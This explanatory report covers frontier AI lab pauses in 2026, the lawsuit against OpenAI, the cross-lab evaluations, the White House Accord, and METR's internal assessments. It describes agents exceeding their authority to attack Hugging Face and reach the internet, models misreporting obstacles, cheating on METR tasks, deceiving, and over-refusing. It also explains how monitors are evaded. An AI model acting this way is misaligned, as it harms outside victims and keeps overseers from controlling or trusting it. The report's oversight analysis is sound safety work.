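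OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, citing new security and monitoring requirements, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Research systems now had stronger isolation, and every RL run or evaluation that gave tools to a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol needed a monitor. Like Anthropic's newer jailbreak filters, the monitor starts with a low-compute check on the model's activations and passes anything suspicious to more thorough AI investigators. If staff receive one of the most serious alerts and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

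For Astra's release on 3 September, OpenAI also reported results from a simulation built from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation. It tested whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Both models took the same test, so the difference is probably real. But OpenAI had designed the test around an incident it had just studied, and had trained Astra particularly to respect security limits. In the UK AI Security Institute's supply-chain simulations later that month, Astra behaved worse than its predecessors.

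On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused the RL environments it considered riskier.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a research model in training gained limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report.

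OpenAI spent much of the pause attacking its own defences. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from the research environment, and they found previously unknown flaws, including in nearly all the services that still had some outside connection. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the company will keep models in training off the internet until it considers its safeguards adequate.

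ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's main finding, that it saw no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our ...". There could still be a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. The test used existing models as attackers, so OpenAI will have to repeat it whenever it trains a more capable model.

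OpenAI reacted much faster in September than in July. Its 11-day pause ended on 1 October, so it must have begun on 20 September, the day of the incident. In July, its alarm went off six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. According to IT之家, the company has since built a "control room" that can cut off output from research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A person or a monitor still has to notice the problem and give that order.

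In late September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, said the company had planned to release it in October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the model was not as good as the company wanted at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

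OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, together with the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) says both reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the company's first public model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters.

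The day after the release, OpenAI said that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches customers. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

GPT-6.2 Astra is more likely than GPT-6, the model already on sale, to leave known obstacles out of its reports. This closely resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's published comparison is with GPT-6, not GPT-6.1, so GPT-6.2 may still report its work better than GPT-6.1 did. But on this point, the delay did not produce a better model than GPT-6.

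| What stopped | What prompted it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RL on its latest models for release | The Hugging Face attack | Resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | The attack, and Astra's cyber ability | Restarted 28 August |
| Astra work below the new security standard | OpenAI's own capability tests | Resumed as each project met the standard |
| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and riskier RL environments | Break-ins during tests | RL pause lasted several weeks |
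| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | A model in training got online | Resumed 1 October, without internet access |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's own alignment tests | GPT-6.2 Astra released 17 November |

### Decisions that cost money

These halts are evidence that safety concerns can change what a company does with its most valuable products. OpenAI says the work after July was very costly and delayed its research. It estimates that monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. If GPT-6.1 Astra would otherwise have come out in October, customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new version of OpenAI's best model, while the company was competing with Anthropic for business customers and seeking new funding.

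No law required either company to stop. In May, OpenAI (2026) had explained how its practices fitted California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice, and said that some of its internal practices went beyond legal requirements. But the Preparedness Framework influenced the decisions. It already required safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, and OpenAI applied this rule before it was certain that Astra had reached that level.

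Some of these halts are better evidence of the companies' priorities than others. After the July attack, OpenAI had ordinary reasons to shut things down, because agents had also taken over part of its own research network, and almost any company would respond to that. The decisions on Astra in August and GPT-6.1 Astra in September are better evidence, because OpenAI based them on test results and neither model had attacked anyone, as far as is publicly known.

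Even the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra had a commercial side. Businesses do not want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and gives an unclear account of what it has done, so OpenAI might have delayed such a model without any concern about loss of control. None of the halts of 2026 clearly involved a model that customers loved and that worried only the company's safety researchers, which would be a harder test.

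### Who decided that it was safe to continue

In the most serious cases, the companies stopped only after their models had harmed someone. OpenAI did not pause after its May warnings, and its investigators traced the July attack to their own agents only after the victim had made it public. Anthropic disclosed its breaches more than a week after OpenAI's announcement. Developers can correct mistakes this way if the damage is limited and they can find the cause. But pausing after the harm does not address the worry from the 2010s about a first failure too large to recover from.

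The pauses also covered only part of the companies' work. OpenAI halted RL for two weeks on models intended for release, and afterwards continued smaller-scale training while the largest run waited. It released GPT-6 Astra while still holding back some experiments. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra but not the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, whose prices appear in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that the company made GPT-6 available to all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users in October. A partial halt can be sensible, because the risk comes mainly from the most capable models with the widest access. It also costs much less than stopping development altogether, so a company's willingness to do it is weak evidence that it would accept a long or complete stop.

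In each case, the company that wanted to continue also judged whether its repairs were good enough. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, outside reviewers of OpenAI's internal systems, found further weaknesses and had not verified that OpenAI had fixed them.

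Outsiders also learned of the restarts late. OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August, apparently after it had ended, and reported on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. Anyone relying on public information could not have objected to the October restart until more than three weeks after it happened. The September incident gives some reason to want outsiders to be able to object sooner, because it happened under the controls that OpenAI had considered sufficient in August.

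### What the companies have promised

A company that halts training once may not do so again, particularly if it believes a rival will overtake it. Written commitments are supposed to make such decisions more predictable, but both companies' commitments now take competition into account.

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor's report, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), gives the reason in its title. If a company without a lead pauses, a less careful rival may reach the same capability first, and the careful company loses its customers and its influence over how others use the technology.

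This argument has some merit, but a rule that requires a company to stop only when it has a significant lead removes the promise to stop in the situation where people would most want it. If two companies are only weeks apart, neither has a significant lead, so neither would have to stop, even if both thought their safeguards inadequate. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, which let outsiders see the danger but do not oblige the company to halt.

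OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It presents this as a response to changes in existing risks. If a dangerous capability is freely available elsewhere, one company prevents less harm by withholding it.

OpenAI attached four conditions to the clause. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause is therefore narrower than a general permission to keep up with competitors, although OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met the conditions. The last condition sets a low standard if the rival has almost no safeguards.

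The clause could soon matter because OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach abilities comparable to those behind the July attack. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, so the clause could be changed or dropped.

In February 2026, Transformer headlined its article on Anthropic's policy change "The end of voluntary pauses", yet within six months Anthropic and OpenAI had both voluntarily paused some of their work. Anthropic had already given up its pledge, and OpenAI did not invoke its clause about rivals. This suggests that pressure from employees, customers and the public, or the companies' own alarm, can lead to a pause that no written rule requires. But the companies could decide not to pause next time without breaking a promise. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,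 wants tools for coordinating the pace of development between companies and countries, which would reduce the disadvantage of pausing alone.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety. His office calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. That is nearly the opposite of the hopeful reading of the halts, that OpenAI gave up speed for safety.

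Bonta described the attack as one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) traces the number to OpenAI, which, according to the complaint, told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, the month before the Hugging Face attack.

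The state claims that OpenAI violated state law against unfair business practices and that its conduct is a public nuisance. The state wants the court to order changes, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per defendant per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $200,000 per defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court might count violations differently, and an order to change how the company trains and tests models could cost it far more.

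OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also quotes him as saying that OpenAI has worked extensively and openly to understand and correct the behaviour, including through technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards. Anthropic's breaches support his point that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, but they do not show whether OpenAI took adequate precautions. The company has acknowledged that its monitors were not running on the tests in July.

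No court has yet ruled on any of the claims. If California wins the order it wants, OpenAI would have to follow it regardless of what its rivals released.

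## Rival labs testing each other and agreeing common standards

A company loses less by pausing if its competitors pause too, and a safety test is more convincing if someone other than the developer runs it. Rival developers therefore have reason to cooperate. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and in 2026 the largest American developers began to negotiate common standards.

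### The 2025 exchange

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies used the ordinary paid developer API, and each relaxed some of the safety filters around its models so that the other's tests could run. The results therefore describe the models themselves and not ChatGPT or the Claude app, which had extra protections. The companies showed each other their findings before publishing them on 27 August.

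Anthropic relied mainly on its automated auditing agent and averaged the scores over about 1,250 long conversations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did badly on misuse. When their standing instructions encouraged it, they gave detailed help with terrorist attacks, drug recipes and spyware, usually after a simple request. GPT-4.1 recommended cryptocurrency and funds that borrow to invest to a 68-year-old widow worried about volatile markets, which would have roughly tripled her fees. Claude Opus 4 did many similar things but took more persuading. Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

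Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were the most likely to encourage users who seemed to be suffering from delusions, often after first advising them to get help. Even o3 went along with a simulated cancer patient whose story grew from a suspicion about an oncologist into a conspiracy involving several murders. Of the models tested, o3 was also the most likely to refuse harmless requests, refusing them in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

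OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in its tests for false answers, which were run without web access. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also made up more. On a set of short factual questions, o3 and the two Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers. If half of the answers each model gives are right, a model that refuses 70 out of 100 questions gives 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones, while a model that refuses 10 gives 45 of each. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

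To test resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored somewhat lower than o3 and o4-mini, and their main weakness was the simple trick of asking how people did something harmful in the past. But after reading the transcripts, OpenAI's researchers concluded that most of the difference came from their automatic grader, which had marked tactful refusals as failures. In another test, where a user tried to override a developer's instructions, the Claude models were the best at following the developer. OpenAI had built that test from attacks on its own models, which may have given Claude an advantage.

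OpenAI also ran 100 trials of each of 13 scenarios, designed with Apollo Research, that pushed a model towards breaking a rule and lying about it. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of such behaviour, and Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without it. Overall, there was almost no difference between the two companies' models.

### What the rivals learned

Neither company pointed to a specific flaw that its own tests had missed. OpenAI said Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities, and Bowman and colleagues said only that OpenAI's results had taught them about limitations in Claude. The exercise mostly confirmed what the developers already believed, but this was still useful to outsiders, who had often had to rely on the developer's own claims.

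Much of what the companies learned was about the tests themselves. OpenAI's grader made more mistakes with the Claude models than with OpenAI's own. GPT-4o and o3 made obvious errors with tools in about 6% of the transcripts, almost certainly because Anthropic had built its software around Claude. A company that tests only its own models may never notice how closely its tests fit them.

OpenAI could also read Claude's chain of thought, and found that o3 usually stated that it was going to lie, while Opus 4 often avoided words associated with deception even when it deceived. A monitor that looks for such words would work worse on Opus 4. Anthropic could not make the same comparison because it had no access to the reasoning of OpenAI's models.

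The results are more credible because each company published some that favored its competitor. Anthropic rated OpenAI's o3 as aligned as its own models or better, although the judge was a Claude model. The judge usually had no information about which model it was scoring. However, both companies tested only models that were already on sale, so the exercise could not have stopped a dangerous release. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out.

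Anthropic expected such exchanges to remain a small part of its testing because they take so much organising. It thought publishing its test materials would help other developers and outside testers more easily. It is unclear whether the two companies have repeated the exercise. In September 2026 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, proposed that competing labs test each other's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). This would go further than the 2025 exchange because a rival could find a fault in time for it to be fixed before release.

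### The talks of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He cited the Hugging Face attack, the danger from swarms of misaligned agents, and AI systems that help to build their successors. Fladgate summarises his three steps:

1. Outside evaluators get permanent access to AI companies to verify their safety measures.
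2. The leading companies coordinate on common safety standards.
3. Democratic and authoritarian governments coordinate with each other.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, but the other two need partners. Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay. Employees also called for a slower pace, in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", but they can't commit their employers to one.

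Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body before the essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hassabis had publicly proposed a similar body in July. He wanted the US government to back it and compared it to FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

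The companies went ahead without the government. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new oversight. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would get more involved.

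The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing before release, decide how developers should report safety incidents, and certify auditors. It would also specify how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already have a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. It is taking public comments on a jailbreak framework until 21 December, and has invited outside experts to contribute (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). The new authority would have more power than the Forum to put its standards into practice, and might test models itself.

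In late September the companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They were still discussing who should lead it and had not said how it would enforce its standards. Nor had they settled how its work would fit with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that already tests frontier models. Some people in the working group thought the office had too few resources for the job.

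### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* explains, each company agreed to four layers of control:

- **Monitoring.** The company watches its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they break into computer systems.
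- **An internal team.** Its staff check that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- **An outside auditor.** An independent organisation assesses the same controls.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive the reports and make sure that the company acts on them.

Zuckerberg signed the accord, although he rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. The accord mostly fits that view, because each company controls its own models and chooses its own auditor. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, but they set no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI.

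The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, officials met the companies and announced some, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it will introduce controls on its models' alignment. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review its compliance.

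These dates leave little time for a serious first review. A company that hired its auditor on the last permitted day would have a month before the committee met. The minimum standards are due on the same day as the review, so the committee might be judging compliance with rules that had only just come into force. At the January meetings, the committee could still find out whether the companies have set up the four layers, but it will probably learn little about whether the controls work.

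### Why competitors find it hard to slow down together

Every company might prefer a slower, safer race, and each might still choose to go fast. Suppose two companies are equally advanced, and each can slow down or carry on. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for each company, with higher numbers better:

| | B slows down | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
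| **A carries on** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by carrying on whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if B carries on. The same is true for B, so both carry on and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had slowed down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

An agreement changes this only if breaking it has a cost. Suppose a company that secretly carries on is caught with probability *q* and then loses *F*. Its expected gain from cheating on a partner that has slowed down is 4 − *qF*, so it has no reason to cheat if

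4 − *qF* ≤ 3, which means *qF* ≥ 1.

With a penalty of 2, the other company would have to catch at least half of all violations, and if there were no penalty, even catching all of them would achieve nothing. Amodei's three steps make sense in these terms because permanent evaluators inside a company would raise *q*, the chance of catching a violation, though his plan does less about the penalty, *F*.

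According to Fladgate, Zuckerberg argues that companies already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace without coordinating. If he is right, the 4 in the table is too high, because a company that raced ahead alone might cause an accident, lose its customers and end up with 2. It would then prefer to slow down as long as its rival did. But it would still carry on if it expected its rival to, so even then the companies need good reasons to trust each other. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work in 2026 without an agreement, which gives his argument some support, but they did so mostly after their models had broken into real systems.

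Competition law is another obstacle, because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell. Such agreements tend to raise prices and reduce choice. If the three leading AI companies agreed to delay their next models, a regulator could see that in much the same way, whatever their reasons. Joint testing standards are easier to defend, since many industries have them, but they can be illegal if companies use them to keep competitors out.

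Amodei therefore asked for a narrow exemption that would let the leading companies coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce competition law, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", or companies protecting their lead. His suspicion is reasonable, because companies could use a safety exemption to slow a competitor. But without some legal protection, the companies may avoid the agreements about pace that would matter most, and keep to uncontroversial standards.

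### Which promises outsiders can check

It is easy to check whether a company has done something visible by the date it promised, but much harder to find out whether it has done it well.

| Promise | What outsiders could check | What happens if a company breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Hire an auditor by 31 December | Whether it names one, but not how much the auditor may see | No legal penalty |
| Have minimum internal standards by 31 January | The standards, if it publishes them | No legal penalty |
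| Hold a board review by 31 January | Whether the committee met, but not what it read | No legal penalty, and the promise is only to "aim" for it |
| Follow the planned authority's standards | Depends on rules not yet written | Not yet decided |
| Slow down together | Very little without access to training records | No agreement exists |

Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* confirms that the accord includes no penalties, names no auditors and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. The accord also doesn't specify what the auditors must test. A company could keep its promise by hiring a friendly auditor and giving it a narrow task. This problem has already arisen with the pledges to let evaluators work inside the companies. In November, researchers complained that OpenAI's version gave evaluators much less access than Altman had promised, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI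 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Other promises have the same weakness. In November ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and six governments backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed, and that nobody has explained how to enforce the agreement. On 4 December King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles, which AI companies helped to write. Under the principles, developers would share "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", but The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles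 aren't meant to shape regulation.

A public promise may have some legal force even if it carries no penalty. California has accused OpenAI in a lawsuit of misleading the public about safety. If courts accept such claims, a company that falsely announced it had met the accord's milestones might also be liable. That would only punish false statements, though, and a company could avoid the risk by promising less.

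Earlier promises had mixed results. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by leading AI companies. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that within about a year the companies had made some progress on red-teaming and cybersecurity, but still had work to do on publishing what their systems can do and on giving outsiders a way to report problems. After Trump's election in 2024, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises, and only some said they would. The accord depends on companies exposing themselves to criticism as well as doing work in private, and they seem to have done better at the private work.

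### Fast rules or self-serving ones

Supporters of voluntary standards can point to how quickly the companies have acted. The six companies signed the accord 17 days after Amodei's essay appeared, and the last of the new deadlines falls about four months after the signing. Meanwhile, the draft executive order had stalled and Congress was making little progress. The companies also understand their systems better than regulators do. Mondaq argues that a law prescribing every technical safeguard could soon be out of date, whereas an independent auditor can keep up with the technology. In text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories acknowledged that governments might later turn the measures into law. Even imperfect standards could give lawmakers a tested starting point.

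Critics object that the companies with the most to lose from strict rules are writing them. Stan reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI. Three of the main developers are designing the planned authority, which would decide which models count as frontier models and what their developers must do. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear the authority will become a barrier to smaller competitors, especially those that release their models openly. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes create organisations mainly to show that they are responding to public fears.

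The authority could fail by being too strict with competitors or too lenient with its founders. Meta and many open-model developers would probably not face assessment at first, which reduces their immediate burden but lets them move ahead while the founders wait. If the authority later covers them, they will have to follow standards they had little part in writing.

The plan is modelled on FINRA, which is less voluntary than the comparison suggests. American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, FINRA can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. As planned in September, the AI authority would copy FINRA's self-regulation without a law requiring membership or a federal agency supervising it. OpenAI and Anthropic do not claim that voluntary measures are enough. Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety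 Rules* that on 30 November the two companies' leaders again called for tighter guardrails and cited their companies' recent pauses.

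## Outside assessors inside the labs

The White House Accord commits each company to hire an outside auditor but leaves open how much the auditor may see. Outside researchers already had some experience with this problem. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent groups test its models before release, and METR, the nonprofit where Cotra works, has tested models from several developers since 2023. These tests show what a nearly finished model can do, but they show much less about how a company uses and monitors its models before release. In 2026, METR began studying that use and monitoring from inside the companies.

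### Means, motive and opportunity

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their unedited chains of thought. The companies also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI and how quickly it was improving. METR published the results in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

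METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. For example, copies of a model might use a company's processors for work that nobody had assigned. METR divided the question into means (the harmful things agents are able to do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). A rogue deployment needs all three, so good monitoring can make up for a model's growing abilities, at least for a while.

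According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. In one benchmark, they had to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. They did much worse at tasks that needed strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of what an opponent would do. An agent would need these skills to stay hidden from a company that was looking for it.

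To judge agents' motives, METR collected incidents from system cards, the companies' private reports and its own tests. It rated how far each agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much the agent had done to hide this. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or broke rules to finish, or to look as if they had finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. An agent might therefore start a rogue deployment as a shortcut in its work, without any larger plan.

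The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The companies' monitors caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied and an agent could fool or disable them. One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and got past existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. A model doing hard work has to write such notes in its chain of thought, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to get past the monitors.

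METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It judged that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR warned that more robust rogue deployments would become much more plausible within months because capabilities were advancing quickly.

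One of METR's reasons for reassurance has since weakened. It had found that none of the companies' best models could reason at length without writing the reasoning down. By September, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less reliable for monitoring than its predecessor's.

The July attack on Hugging Face also came close to what METR had described. It was not exactly a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started the agents itself as part of a test, but for several days they did things that nobody at OpenAI had authorised or noticed. The agents did not stop OpenAI from containing them once it knew what they were doing, which fits the other half of METR's conclusion.

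### What the companies could keep out

METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, which gave METR more independence than in earlier work of this kind.

The companies still had a good deal of control over what the public learned. Any of them could have left the project without explanation until it approved the use of its information. The report covers four companies, but readers would not know if a fifth had left after a bad result. The companies could also remove or anonymise details, and METR mentioned this only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

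METR admits that it needs good relations with the companies and that this influenced its decisions. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Readers therefore learn that monitors varied in quality, but not which company had the worst ones. One reader commented under the summary that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation.

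The companies have less influence through money, because METR accepts no payment for this work, although developers give it free access to their models. Donors committed about $71 million to METR in six months of 2026. Access has not stopped METR from criticising the companies that provide it. Eleven days before the risk report appeared, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, which covered the danger from automated AI research. METR said Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

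### One model, three measurements

In June, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI gave METR the final model, another version without some of the usual safeguards, the unedited chain of thought, and updated answers to questions from the spring. Even with this access, METR could not reliably measure how capable the model was.

METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Researchers give the model tasks of many lengths and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

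chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the time a person would need, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same standard software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count such attempts, and the result depended almost entirely on that decision:

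| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its normal practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR can measure reliably |

In an invented example where *k* is 1, a model that succeeds at 60% of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of 12 hours. At 90% the horizon is 72 hours, and at 97% it is about 260. So when a model does well on the longest tasks available, a few disputed results can change the estimate greatly. Leaving out the cheating did not solve the problem, because METR then had no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

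METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this judgement on the general trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had given it, so the outside assessment of one of the most important risks depended partly on the company's own data.

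OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the published account. METR understood that they would check only for confidential information, and says it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public material, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR found the model's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed it and told METR about it, which suggested that the company would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning seems to make both good and bad behaviour hard to interpret. Someone would have to check whether the monitors still worked, and METR says that a test before release cannot establish this because the check requires deep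 access to the company's internal systems.

In an evaluation published on 26 June, METR listed OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal agents among the reassuring signs. Fifteen days later, OpenAI agents began attacking Hugging Face from a set of tests that OpenAI had not connected to those monitors.

### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the attack. They initially had two days on site, and two further invitations brought the total to six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack.

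Reading 70,000 items at one a minute would take nearly 1,170 hours, while three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144. The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. The investigation produced the fullest outside account of the attack, but no human independent of the company has read most of the evidence.

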